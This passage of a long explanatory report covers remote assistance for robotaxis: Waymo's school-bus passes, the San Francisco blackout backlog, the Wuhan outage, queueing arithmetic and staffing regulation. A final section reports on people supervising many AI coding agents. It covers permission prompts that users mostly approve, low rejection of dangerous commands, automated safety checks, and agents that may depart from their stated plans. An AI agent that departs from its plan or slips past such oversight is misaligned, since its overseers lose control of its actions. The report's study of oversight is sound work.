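The case is awkward for Waymo because the software's first decision was right. The car had stopped, and it would have stayed within the law if it had waited for the stop arms to fold in without asking anyone. Its request gave a person the chance to overrule a correct decision. In a count of requests, this would appear as one short, successful session.

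The agent's mistake was only part of a larger problem with school buses. Texas officials had reported at least 19 illegal passes by Waymo cars since the start of the school year, according to The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026). Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles in December to update their software, but the January incident still happened. Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* reports another incident on 25 March.

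The wrong "no" sent an empty car past a bus that was loading children, whereas a wrong "yes" would have kept the car waiting a little longer. Waymo could require a second agent to confirm any answer that allows a car to pass a possible school bus. If such questions make up one request in a thousand, the second check would add about 0.1 percent to the agents' work, so it would hardly affect the number of cars each of them can support. It would not catch every error, because two people looking at the same unclear picture can make the same mistake.

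## What happens when many vehicles need help at the same time?

The wrong answer about a school bus misled one car, but a power cut that darkens every traffic light in a district can leave hundreds of cars needing help within minutes. An exception is a situation that a machine cannot, or should not, settle without a person. Exceptions are correlated when a shared cause affects many machines at once. The calculation of the repairer's queue did not include correlated exceptions.

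Many robotaxis needed help at the same time in San Francisco in December 2025 and in Wuhan, in central China, three months later. Both times, empty cars stood in the road and blocked traffic, but the causes were different.

### San Francisco: more questions than the staff could answer

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco. More than 137,000 customers lost electricity, according to GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли* ("The traffic lights went out and the robotaxis froze"), a Ukrainian article that reports on Fast Company's study of city documents.

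Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where each vehicle stops and takes its turn. The software can do this by itself but sometimes requests confirmation from a remote assistant. On the day of the fire, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, published three days later. But so many requests arrived at once that a backlog formed, and some cars waited for answers in streets that were already jammed. Waymo had introduced the confirmations as a precaution in its early days, and they had worked in smaller outages.

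Six Waymo cars blocked an intersection at Fisherman's Wharf and seven blocked a road at Alamo Square. The county's transportation authority, SFCTA, reports that at least three cars obstructed emergency services. One delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes, and cars blocked firefighters on the way to two fires, including the one at the substation.

City staff also struggled to reach the company. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that a 911 dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold on Waymo's hotline for first responders. Dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo, totaling nearly three hours, on a day when 911 calls rose by 40 percent. The mayor, Daniel Lurie, could not get through at first either. He eventually messaged Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, and demanded that the company stop the service, which it did. Waymo told its cars to pull over and park, then brought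 them back to their depots in waves. The disruption lasted into the next day.

City officials later cited Waymo data showing nearly 1,600 stops of at least two minutes (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). If Waymo had only 800 to 1,000 cars in the city, as Gioino (2026) reports in *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch*, some cars must have stopped more than once, and KQED and SFCTA cannot be right that more than 1,500 cars stalled. At two minutes or more each, the stops total at least 53 hours. By Waymo's count, its own crews or tow trucks collected 62 cars, and first responders had to move two.

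These numbers took months to come out. In January, Waymo refused to tell state regulators how many cars had stalled or when, calling the information a trade secret, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline*. At a city hearing in March, the company still would not say how long its cars had obstructed traffic. It has not published the number of requests for help or the waiting times, so outsiders cannot reconstruct how the backlog grew.

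### Wuhan: a failure in the shared system

On the evening of 31 March 2026, more than 100 robotaxis from Apollo Go, a service of the Chinese internet company Baidu, froze on the streets of Wuhan. Some stopped on overpasses and elevated roads, and Gioino reports that passengers were stuck for up to two hours.

FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) ("User test: Apollo Go cars can be hailed in parts of Wuhan, four months after the shutdown") describes a passenger whose car moved jerkily from the start, turned a corner and stopped. A message on the screen said to stay inside and wait about five minutes for staff. After ten minutes, the passenger pressed the emergency button, and an agent answered within seconds, blamed a network failure and agreed that the passenger could get out. 凤凰网's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026) ("Apollo Go reported to have resumed service in Wuhan") describes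 another passenger, whose emergency calls from the car kept getting cut off. That passenger phoned the hotline more than 20 times before anyone answered.

Regulators responded to the Wuhan outage by halting new robotaxi permits across China, according to unnamed sources in a Bloomberg report published by The Straits Times, *China suspends new autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage*. Companies could not add cars, start new tests or enter new cities. The halt also applied to WeRide and Pony.ai, which said their existing services were running normally. The timeline below also draws on Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026) and a second Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, *China resumes issuing robotaxi licences after long freeze* (2026).

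| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 31 March, 8:57 p.m. | Wuhan police start receiving reports of cars blocking roads |
| 1 April | Police report no injuries and suspect a system failure; Apollo Go suspends service throughout Wuhan |
| April | Three national agencies call in city officials and demand safety reviews; new permits stop |
| Late June | The industry-wide review ends |
| Early July | Residents see Apollo Go cars in Wuhan again, some with safety drivers |
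| July | Regulators gradually resume issuing permits |
| 3 August | Passengers can hail cars in three Wuhan districts |
| 5 September | Baidu has still not explained the cause |

Reports attribute the fault to a failure in Baidu's cloud system, the central computers that the cars share. This is the most likely cause, but there is no official explanation. In San Francisco, the cars could still drive and the link to the staff still worked, so seventy more assistants would have shortened the queue. In Wuhan, more assistants would probably have achieved little because the cars themselves had stopped working properly. More hotline staff would have helped the passengers but would not have eased the traffic.

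When remote staff cannot restart the cars, someone has to go to each one. GSMinfo quotes Missy Cummings, who estimates that a robotaxi blockage takes about 20 minutes on average to resolve. At that rate, ten crews would need more than three hours to clear 100 cars.

A single event could also cause both problems. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, asks what would have happened in San Francisco if the power cut had also taken down the wireless networks. The cars would still have needed help with dark traffic signals but could not have requested it. Smith says he did not know whether Waymo had backup connections.

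### Why the average ratio is no guide

Suppose a company has 800 robotaxis on the road in one city and 70 assistants on duty. On a normal day, each car asks for help once an hour, and each answer takes half a minute. About 13 requests arrive each minute, and if they are independent, more than 25 arrive in the same minute only about twice a day. The requests keep about seven assistants busy on average, a tenth of those on duty.

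Then the power fails, and each car reaches a dark signal after every three minutes of driving and asks for confirmation every time. At first, cars send 267 requests a minute, 20 times the normal number, but 70 assistants can answer only 140 a minute. After five minutes, more than 300 cars are standing still.

As in the repairer's queue, a waiting car cannot send another request, so the backlog levels off. At that point, 140 cars a minute get an answer and drive for three minutes before asking again, so 420 cars are moving at any time. The other 380 are stopped, with 70 getting help and 310 waiting in the queue for an average of 2.2 minutes. These numbers depend heavily on how often the cars ask for help.

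| Share of dark signals at which a car asks | Assistants busy | Cars stopped | Average wait for an assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 13 | 13 | None |
| 50% | 62 | 62 | About 1 second |
| 75% | 70 | 240 | 1.2 minutes |
| 100% | 70 | 380 | 2.2 minutes |

There is almost no queue until the cars ask for help at a little more than half of the signals, and then it grows quickly. The queue also grows sharply with the size of the outage. If 400 cars were affected and all of them asked at every signal, 57 would be stopped at any time. With 800 cars, nearly seven times as many would be stopped. A company could therefore handle several small outages easily and wrongly conclude that it was ready for a large one.

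The company in the example has only about 11 cars per assistant, compared with Waymo's worldwide figure of 43, yet nearly half of its cars are stuck. The ratio of cars to assistants doesn't show how many cars might need help at once. A larger fleet with a larger pool of assistants doesn't solve this, because pooling evens out requests that arrive at random, while a power cut makes the cars need help at the same time.

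The real blackout was milder than the example. If every car asked for confirmation, the example would produce 1,600 stops of more than two minutes in about 12 minutes, while Waymo's cars made that many during the entire outage. But Waymo says its cars ask only "occasionally". If they had asked at one signal in ten, with the other numbers as in the example, the pool would have been overwhelmed only once answers took almost three minutes each. Perhaps the cars asked much more often than usual, fewer assistants were available, or each answer took much longer. Smith suggests that companies may also manage their queues so badly that delays become even longer than the staff shortage alone would explain.

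### Where the cars wait

A car that waits for help in a parking space harms almost nobody, so the most direct defence is for cars to leave traffic before they wait. SAE International, the engineering body that defines the levels of driving automation, calls the state in which a car can safely remain a minimal risk condition. A level 4 car must reach one without human help, while a level 3 car relies on a person who is ready to take over. Smith has argued for four years that the definition needs a minimum standard. In his view, a car that pauses in a traffic lane where a human driver would not is arguably only at level 3.

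Such a standard would not shorten the queue. In the example, 380 cars would still be waiting, and if each needed six metres of kerb, they would take up about 2.3 kilometres. Spaces are hard to find in a jammed city, and a car may have to cross an intersection to reach one. Passengers would also wait longer, because the car has to rejoin the traffic afterwards. These drawbacks are acceptable if they keep a lane clear for an ambulance.

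Waymo's cars already look for a place to pull over when they lose their connection. In San Francisco the cars were still connected, as far as is known, but were waiting for a slow response. A time limit, after which a car treats an unanswered request as a lost connection, would cover both situations. Aurora's trucks already follow a rule of this kind. Such a rule might have helped in Wuhan too, but only if the cars could still drive without the central system.

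### Fewer questions

Waymo chose the most cost-effective defence, which is to reduce the number of requests for help. It updated its software to give the cars information about regional outages so that they could cross dark intersections more decisively. In the example, if cars ask for help at one signal in ten instead of at every signal, the number of stopped cars falls from 380 to 13.

When a car doesn't ask for help, the company gives up a second opinion, which matters most when an intersection is more complicated than the software assumes. During the blackout, police officers directed traffic by hand at some intersections, and a car that treats one of these as an ordinary four-way stop could drive against an officer's signals. Hogan reports in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that Waymo recalled its cars in November 2026 for a software update because of problems with closed freeway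 lanes and manually controlled intersections. The article does not link the recall to the change after the blackout, but the recall is still a good reason for cars to keep asking when there are people in the intersection and to skip the question when the intersection is clear.

One assistant can also answer the same question for hundreds of cars at once. Chinmay Jain, Waymo's director of product management, told the March hearing that the company can now send a message to the whole fleet during a regional outage, so that cars "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance", as Wang quotes him.

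A mistake in a fleet-wide message, such as telling cars to pass a school bus, could endanger children all over the city rather than at one stop. A second person should therefore check the message before it is sent, even though the queue grows in the meantime. In the example, more than 300 cars would already have stopped if the message went out after five minutes. The message also has to travel through the company's central system, so it can't help if that system fails.

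At the hearing, the city's emergency management and fire departments recommended a similar link that would feed their "avoid the area" notices directly into Waymo's software. Sam Cooper, who manages Waymo's incident response programme, would not commit to it.

### More answers, in a better order

Triage means answering the most urgent requests first, regardless of the order in which they arrive. SFCTA reports that Waymo has created a triage system for operational problems. Triage doesn't reduce total waiting time, but it can shorten the wait for the cars that do the most harm. Suppose one request in ten in the example comes from a car that is blocking an emergency vehicle or a busy junction. If assistants answer those requests immediately, the urgent cars save more than two minutes each, while the others wait 2.5 minutes instead of 2.2.

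It is hard to tell which cars are urgent. A car may not detect that it is in an ambulance's way, and an assistant who opens every request to check has already used most of the time needed to answer it. Smith also noticed in pictures of the blackout that some robotaxis were blocking others. A company that treats each car separately could help one at the back of a line while the one in front is still stuck. Ranking requests by urgency therefore requires software that covers the whole street and accounts for each car's effect on its neighbours.

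Reserve staff would shorten the queue for everyone. Keeping up with the example's requests takes 114 assistants, and leaving some margin would take about 130, which is 60 more than the company has. Each position takes four employees to fill, so the company would have to hire 240 people who would have almost nothing to do on most days. Calling in people who normally do other jobs costs much less, but they have to be trained and they arrive after the queue has formed. They would help in an outage that lasts hours, as San Francisco's did, but would be of little use in the first ten minutes.

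Waymo says it has improved its ability to add staff during major incidents. At the hearing, Cooper could not say how many people it had added. Myrna Melgar, who chaired the hearing, told KQED that Waymo's support was "adequate for the day-to-day" but not for a disaster.

The phone line for emergency services needs its own reserve, because dispatchers' calls shouldn't compete with routine work. This is a smaller problem, since there were only 31 calls, compared with thousands of dark traffic signals. In December, the dispatcher waited more than 50 minutes. From July 2026, a California law requires robotaxi companies to let first responders reach a human operator by phone within 30 seconds.

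Spreading assistants across several centres protects against the loss of a building, its power or its network connection. Waymo has four centres, none of them in California, so an earthquake in San Francisco would not disable any of them. If the company in the example lost a centre with 20 of its 70 assistants during the blackout, 500 cars would be stopped instead of 380. To keep 70 assistants after losing one of four equal centres, a company has to pay for about 93 on duty, a third more.

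Opening more centres helps with a surge of requests only if it adds operators. Bilal Mahmood, the city supervisor who called the hearing, asked how the city could rely on operators in the Philippines during an emergency. Jain replied that their location had made no difference in the blackout, which is plausible if the problem was a backlog. Separate centres would not have helped in Wuhan either if they had all depended on the same failed system.

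### Fewer cars

A company can also take cars off the road until the remaining staff can cope, as Zoox says it does. In the example, if the company withdraws 310 of its 800 cars, about 410 of the other 490 are moving at any time, almost as many as the 420 that were moving before, because the extra cars were mostly adding to the queue. But the company has to act early, because cars on their way to a depot also meet dark traffic signals and ask for help, and a car with a passenger has to finish the trip or leave the passenger somewhere.

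Two later stoppages in San Francisco show how much timing matters. On 4 July 2026, more than 100,000 people came to the city for the fireworks, and dozens of Waymos got stuck in the traffic afterwards. Some ran out of battery and had to be towed, according to The Machine Record's *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic*, an entry in an online incident registry. The shared cause this time was congestion, and no instruction from an assistant could have freed a boxed-in car. ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026) quotes a letter from Mayor Lurie saying that manual overrides meant for public safety reportedly "did not work as designed". The city now uses geofences, digital boundaries around an area, to keep robotaxis away from large events.

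On 18 November, heavy rain flooded streets in the Bay Area. According to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*, Waymo had tracked the storm in advance and reduced its fleet before pausing service at about 11 a.m. One car still blocked a flooded intersection, and another broke down elsewhere. Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) describes several other blocked intersections before the pause. The disruption looks much less serious than in the December blackout. This may be partly because the fleet was smaller, though a company also has more time to prepare for a forecast storm than for a substation fire.

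Withdrawing cars also leaves people without transport when they may need it most. Smith told ABC7 San Francisco that restricting robotaxis could work in the short term in some situations, but that a city still has to get a janitor home at night and an emergency room technician to the hospital. Withdrawals become more disruptive as more people depend on robotaxis. A city with a few hundred of them can rely on buses and taxis for an evening, but one whose residents have given up their cars and whose taxi drivers have found other work would have far fewer alternatives.

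## Who sets the ratio, and on what grounds?

In most places, the company that runs the robotaxis decides how many of them each remote worker supports. It has a financial reason to choose a high number, and a few governments have considered setting a limit. California came close in 2026, but its legislature removed the numerical limit from the bill before passing it.

### What the saving is worth

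Remote staff cost per vehicle-hour is a worker's hourly cost divided by the number of vehicles she supports. The table uses an invented cost of $30 an hour.

| Vehicles per remote worker | Remote staff cost per vehicle-hour | Saving compared with the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $30.00 | – |
| 3 | $10.00 | $20.00 |
| 5 | $6.00 | $4.00 |
| 20 | $1.50 | $4.50 |
| 40 | $0.75 | $0.75 |

At 20 vehicles per worker, the labor cost per vehicle is 95 percent lower than at one vehicle per worker. Doubling the ratio to 40 saves another 75 cents per vehicle per hour. Waymo's fleet drives about ten miles for each paid ride, which takes half an hour at 20 miles an hour, so the saving is about 38 cents a ride.

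A company that goes from 20 cars per worker to 40 therefore accepts longer queues in a blackout for a few dimes a ride.

A large company can reply that small savings add up. Sidley's *China Moves Toward Nationwide Autonomous Vehicle Regulation* (2026), a law firm's briefing, cites an estimate of 500,000 robotaxis on Chinese roads by 2030. If each drove 12 hours a day, going from 20 cars per worker to 40 would save $4.5 million a day at the invented cost and cut the number of people to hire and train from about 50,000 to 25,000. That is a serious argument, but as the fleet grows, one power cut could also strand more cars.

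By a rough estimate from Waymo's published totals, 70 remote-help agents on duty around the clock at $30 an hour would cost about 88 cents per ride, or 9 cents per mile. The real figure may be lower because about half of the agents work in the Philippines, where wages are lower.

### China's one officer for three taxis

The Chinese Ministry of Transport's *(Trial) Guidelines on Transportation Safety Services for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) require at least one remote safety officer for every three fully driverless taxis. The city government must approve the arrangement, and the taxis must stay in designated areas. Automated buses must still carry a driver or safety officer, and trucks should in principle carry one too.

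The guidelines do not explain why the number is three. But the officers must be able to take control of a vehicle and handle emergencies. That makes them more like remote drivers on standby than Waymo's assistants, so a low number makes more sense for them. Operators must also write a safety plan covering staffing, risks and emergency response, have it professionally reviewed, and submit it to the local transport, police and emergency authorities. On paper, then, a Chinese company must both meet the minimum and show that its staffing is adequate.

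WeRide and Pony.ai report 40 and 30 cars per remote worker, far above the ministry's limit of three per safety officer. Regulators have loosened that limit, according to Human Progress, but it's unclear what replaced it. The Georgetown University centre that translated the guidelines had seen no final version by October 2025. The companies may also be counting assistants who answer requests, whereas the ministry counts safety officers.

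The comment period for a separate proposal for mandatory national safety standards closed on 13 April 2026, shortly after the Wuhan stoppage that led regulators to halt new permits. Sidley still describes Chinese regulation as fragmented.

Germany and Britain have focused on who is responsible. Germany's 2021 legislation provides for a technical supervisor, a person who can disable a vehicle or approve a manoeuvre from a control centre. It defines what this person must be able to do but not how many vehicles they may supervise. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act of 2024 provides for licensing the operators of vehicles with no user in charge and leaves most of their detailed duties to regulations. Under rules like these, a company can assign more cars to each supervisor as its software improves, but someone still has to judge when the number is too high.

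### How California dropped its number

California's Senate Bill 1246, by state senator Dave Cortese, started with the same ratio as China. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1246* (2026), an analysis of the first version, describes a requirement for at least one remote worker per three robotaxis "at all times", with a $5,000 penalty for each violation. Within four months, the ratio was changed and then dropped.

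| Version of the bill | What it required of remote staffing |
|---|---|
| 24 March 2026 | At least one remote worker for every three robotaxis |
| 18 May | At least one for every five |
| Hearing of 1 July | Enough staff to respond immediately to all calls and incidents |
| Signed 30 September | Enough communications capacity for the maximum number of simultaneous remote sessions |

Cortese argued that remote workers are responsible for dozens of vehicles at a time and that firefighters and police cannot wait for an understaffed company to respond. His main evidence was the December blackout. The bill's sponsor, the service workers' union SEIU, also argued that because the cars replace drivers in the United States, the remote jobs should be in the country too. A minimum ratio creates many such jobs, which explains some of the union's interest but doesn't make the safety argument wrong.

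The minimum would have raised Waymo's cost for these workers from 88 cents a ride to about $5 with one worker for every three cars, or about $3 with one for every five. These figures assume that the minimum applied to cars on the road and that workers cost $30 an hour.

The research behind the second number was Bogg and Birrell's *Overloaded, underloaded or in control*. Earlier estimates of how many automated vehicles one person could supervise ranged from 2 to 12, partly because most studies mixed watching with intervening. Bogg and Birrell tested only watching. According to the California Assembly Committee on Transportation's *SB 1246* (2026), supervisors' awareness and decisions were best with five vehicles, and they could briefly cope with up to nine. With only three, they tended to micromanage, mistaking normal driving for a problem and handing over control unnecessarily. Birrell, quoted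 by Coventry University, said that five vehicles "are enough to keep operations efficient without overwhelming the human operator."

This is reasonable evidence against the bill's original minimum of one worker for every three cars, since a company that staffed at that minimum would have put its workers in the range where they micromanaged. It is weak evidence for a limit of five on companies like Waymo, whose assistants answer requests rather than watch cars.

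In its testimony *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization*, Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, also objected that the bill imposed the same requirements on remote drivers and remote assistants although their tasks are vastly different. In the example of the van blocking a lane, fan-out was 17 for a remote driver and 49 for an assistant, so one limit for both is hard to justify.

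In June, the transportation committee's analysis recommended removing the ratio. It argued that the same research suggested higher ratios were still safe, that the cars would keep improving, and that a $5,000 penalty was too heavy for a new industry. It also suggested waiting to see how companies handled the new 30-second rule for emergency responders' calls, as the Autonomous Vehicle Industry Association had urged. The research only partly supports the committee, because nine vehicles is far fewer than 40.

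The remote staffing duty that replaced the ratio did not last either. The California Assembly Committee on Communications and Conveyance's *SB 1246* (2026) lists a duty to have enough remote staff to respond immediately to every call and incident. CalMatters' *SB 1246* (2026), which summarizes the final law, mentions only communications capacity for remote sessions and applies the staffing duty to the local technicians sent to stranded cars. In the blackout example, 70 assistants could hold at most 70 sessions at once, so a company might meet the requirement with network capacity for 70 sessions and still have 310 cars waiting.

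The final law does address other parts of the December failure. According to The Legal 500's *California Enacts New Emergency Response Requirements For Autonomous Vehicle Manufacturers* (2026), companies must immediately tell local governments where their cars are during a fleet-wide failure and send technicians to those that remote staff cannot recover. Cities and counties can seek penalties of up to $10,000 for each vehicle that blocks emergency operations for more than 30 minutes. Most of these requirements take effect in July 2028.

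### No number in Washington either

Senator Edward J. Markey's office found no federal standards for remote assistance. In a March 2026 press release, it promised a bill on where remote staff work, their qualifications, transmission delay and reporting (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026). The release did not mention a ratio, and it is unclear whether Markey has introduced the bill.

Other federal efforts have not produced a limit. The Department of Transportation's strategy for automated vehicles, released in September, creates no new binding duties. A bill introduced in August by Representative Kevin Mullin would require a 24-hour emergency hotline, but The Legal 500 expects no action on it in the current Congress.

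Federal law could remove a state limit. The SELF DRIVE Act, introduced in the House in February, would override state and local laws on automated vehicles, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee. The committee called it speculative whether the act would pass.

### A fixed cap or proof of enough staff

A fixed cap is easy to enforce because an inspector can count the remote workers and the cars on the road without confidential data from the company. A cap also protects the public if a company misjudges how many staff it needs. Waymo's system had coped with smaller outages before the December blackout, so the company might well have told a regulator in good faith that its staffing was adequate.

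In the blackout example, a cap of five cars per assistant would have put 160 assistants on duty for the 800 cars, more than the about 130 needed to handle the worst case with some margin. A cap of ten cars per assistant would have put 80 on duty, which is too few.

But the cap would require the same 160 people on an ordinary day, when requests keep about seven of them busy. It would also be the same for a company whose cars request help once an hour and one whose cars request it once a week, so a company would save nothing on remote staff by improving its software. It would not have helped much with a failure like Wuhan's either.

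To comply, the company in the example would need 90 more assistants, who would cost $2,700 an hour. If a city could impose the $5,000 penalty only once a day, the company would save money by breaking the rule on any day it operated for more than two hours.

The alternative is to make the company show that it has enough staff for the worst case. This rewards better software, but the number of staff needed depends on assumptions that outsiders cannot check without the company's data. In the example, the company needs at least 114 assistants if its cars ask for help at every dark signal, but only about 13 if they ask at one in ten. The company knows which is closer to the truth, and a regulator without the data has to trust it.

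California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses driverless cars, already uses a general version of this approach. Its rules, adopted in April 2026, require each company to describe its safety case, a structured argument that its cars are safe. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that no single safety standard exists for automated driving, so companies have to say which standards and methods they used. They describe how their evidence supports the case but do not have to submit all of it. This limits paperwork, but a regulator who wanted to check a claim about staffing would have to ask for more evidence. Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) describes notices the department can use to demand information about risky behaviour and other problems.

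The department can also impose limits on fleet size, location, speed and weather, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. If a company left too many cars stranded in a storm, the department could shrink its fleet, which would leave fewer cars per remote worker without anyone having to decide the right ratio. But a regulator would normally learn of the problem only after something had gone wrong.

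A limit on waiting time avoids some of these difficulties. An inspector can test the 30-second rule for emergency calls by phoning the company. But the rule covers only those calls, so a company could meet it with a small dedicated team while hundreds of cars wait in another queue. If the rule covered the cars' own requests, the average wait of 2.2 minutes in the blackout example would violate it.

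Regulators could also use a cap as the default and allow a higher ratio to any company that proves it can manage one. American rules for small drones work a little like this, since they limit each pilot to one aircraft unless the FAA grants a waiver. A robotaxi company that wanted 40 cars per worker would have to show the regulator, in confidence if necessary, how often its cars request help and how long they wait for it. Companies now gain nothing by releasing those figures, but this rule would give them a reason to do so.

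### Which evidence would settle it?

In February 2026, Senator Edward J. Markey asked Waymo for much of the necessary evidence (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026). He requested the frequency of remote assistance requests, the company's internal staffing ratios, its plans for a failed connection, and information on every crash or near miss in which remote assistance played a part. All seven companies he wrote to withheld the frequency of requests.

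The letter also shows how a single count can mislead. A former Waymo remote operator reportedly said in 2021 that he had to step in about 30 times a day. But Waymo had reported only 21 disengagements, in which the automated driving switches off, over more than 600,000 miles in 2020. The senator's office said the reason for the discrepancy was unclear. One possible explanation is that a car can send a question to a person without switching off its automated driving. Regulators therefore have to define what they want companies to count.

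California has since stopped collecting disengagement reports because they gave little insight into safety. Companies now report failures of the driving system, miles driven and immobilizations, in which a driverless car gets stuck. Early versions of SB 1246 would have also required monthly counts of incidents in which remote staff took control. The transportation committee thought much of the bill's reporting duplicated the new rules, and The Legal 500's list of records for the final law does not include these counts. The state will not know how often an answer from remote staff kept a car moving.

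None of this evidence yet shows whether a higher ratio makes the cars less safe. Bogg and Birrell found that people perform worse when they watch too many vehicles, and Colley and colleagues found the same for guiding cars through roadworks. These experiments measured people's performance, not crashes on public roads. The California Assembly Committee on Transportation cites no study that compares crash rates at different ratios. It reports that companies told federal regulators of 927 crashes in the previous 12 months, so a researcher would have crash data but not the matching staffing levels.

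Even with both, a simple comparison between companies could be misleading. A company with better software can assign more cars to each worker and will probably also have fewer crashes, so high ratios might appear to make the cars safer.

Comparing busy and quiet hours within one company would be more informative. Waymo's typical shifts overlap by an hour, so the number of agents on duty may rise sharply at 1 p.m. and fall at 2 p.m., while the software and the streets stay much the same. If cars waited longer or agents made more mistakes just after the overlap ended, that would be good evidence that the number of cars per agent matters. Researchers would have to allow for the distraction of the handover and would need records that only Waymo has.

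## How do people supervise many AI agents at once today?

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by the AI company Anthropic of how people use its products, defines an AI agent as an AI system with tools that let it act, for example by running code or sending messages to other agents. In a sample of almost a million actions that agents took for Anthropic's customers, nearly half were software engineering, so most of the evidence about one person supervising many agents concerns programmers.

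### A working day with several agents

A developer starts the day with a list of tickets, short descriptions of features to add or bugs to fix. She picks three that involve different files and gives each to its own agent, with notes on the relevant code and on what counts as finished. Each agent works in a separate copy of the code. Sometimes an agent stops to ask whether it may run a command or which of two designs she prefers. When an agent finishes, she reads its changes and either sends it back to fix something or opens a pull request, a proposed set of changes for a colleague to review. Once the colleague approves, the developer merges the changes into the shared code and gives the agent another ticket.

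A person supervising many agents approves some actions before an agent takes them, watches for agents that are stuck or going wrong, and checks the results afterwards.

Suppose an agent works on each ticket for an hour. The developer spends five minutes setting the ticket up, five on approvals and questions, and 20 on checking the result. In six hours she can get through 12 tickets, enough to keep two agents busy. If she spends only two minutes glancing at each result, she can get through 30 tickets and keep five agents busy. The increase comes entirely from checking less, since the agents are no more capable.

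Developers put a lot of effort into keeping their agents' work separate. For *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 people in their own research organization at Microsoft who regularly run several agents. Eleven divided the work so that agents would not touch each other's output. One had found that reconciling overlapping changes took longer than doing the tasks one after another. Seven kept written notes on each agent's work, partly because they forgot what they had asked for. One developer, who ran five or six agents at a time, described "pretty much always answering questions from the machine".

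### How many agents people run

In June 2026 interviews with 14 people chosen for their experience, most said they ran two to four agents at once, and eight said they ran three. The most each person had run on their own screens ranged from three to eight, though one also described sending small, isolated problems to 20 agents in the cloud. The typical developer probably runs fewer agents, since these people were chosen for their experience.

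Participants usually started a second agent because they were waiting for the first, so the length of the wait matters. Anthropic measures it in turns of its coding agent, Claude Code. A turn begins when the agent starts working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds in early 2026. If a developer needs 20 seconds to read and answer each reply, the fan-out formula gives 45 ÷ 20 + 1, or about three agents.

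The match with the interviews may be partly luck, because the median includes many people who run a single agent. The longest 0.1% of turns lasted more than 45 minutes in January 2026, up from less than 25 minutes a few months earlier. With 45-minute turns and 20-second replies, the formula would give 136 agents, but nobody can check 45 minutes of programming in 20 seconds. As agents work alone for longer, each result takes longer to check, so the number of agents per person grows much more slowly than turn length.

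Companies that sell agents sometimes make more impressive claims. Long and colleagues cite a claim by Cursor, which makes coding tools, that one engineer with a fleet of agents could take on a software migration planned for 18 months. To estimate a supervisory span from such a claim, an outsider would need to know how many agents ran at once and who checked the work.

Researchers have mostly recorded how many agents people choose to run, which shows their habits rather than their limits. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), a paper on how to hand work to agents, says researchers still need to find out how many agents one expert can reliably oversee without too much fatigue or too many errors. An experiment could assign people two, four or eight agents and count the mistakes that got through. Neither Long and colleagues nor Anthropic assigned people different numbers of agents.

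### Approving actions before the agent takes them

Until August 2026, Claude Code asked for permission before each action unless the user had changed the settings. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97 percent of these requests. Most requests were probably for harmless commands, so the high approval rate alone does not prove that people were careless.

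Anthropic tested whether people reject dangerous requests, using 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each tester's session, it changed one request to show a clearly dangerous command. Testers rejected it only 13.6 percent of the time. The rejection rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

Running several agents could make this worse, because each agent adds its own requests. If people become less careful as requests add up, rather than as hours pass, a person with five agents will stop reading properly much earlier in the day than a person with one.

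The testers had less reason to be careful than a developer at work, because they were not using their own code. Anthropic also published the results to support auto mode, a feature of its own product in which a separate automated check reviews each action and blocks those it judges dangerous. Auto mode blocked 89 percent of the same commands. But a check that blocked every command would score 100 percent, so the figure means little without the rate at which auto mode blocks harmless ones.

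Auto mode also did better in Anthropic's data from real use, though the comparison is weaker. Among sessions that the company's safety system had already flagged, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. An AI model graded the sessions, and the two groups of users may have differed in other ways.

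Many developers had stopped approving individual actions before the default changed. In Anthropic's earlier study, new users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20 percent of sessions, while people who had completed 750 sessions did so in more than 40 percent. Approval therefore does little to limit how many agents people run, because those who find it a burden can turn it off. It would be a much tighter limit if everyone read every request.

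Users are more critical when they have a larger decision to make. They reject 39 percent of the plans that Claude Code presents for whole tasks. A developer with five agents could probably give five plans proper attention, even if she could not do so for 250 separate commands. But an agent may depart from its plan, and *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which experienced developers treated the plan as a reliable guide to what the agent would do.

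Mitchell and colleagues also point out that the person who judges whether an agent's actions are safe to approve is usually the person who wants the task finished. This conflict is a plausible reason for quick approvals, though theirs is a position paper, not an experiment.

### Watching while the agents work

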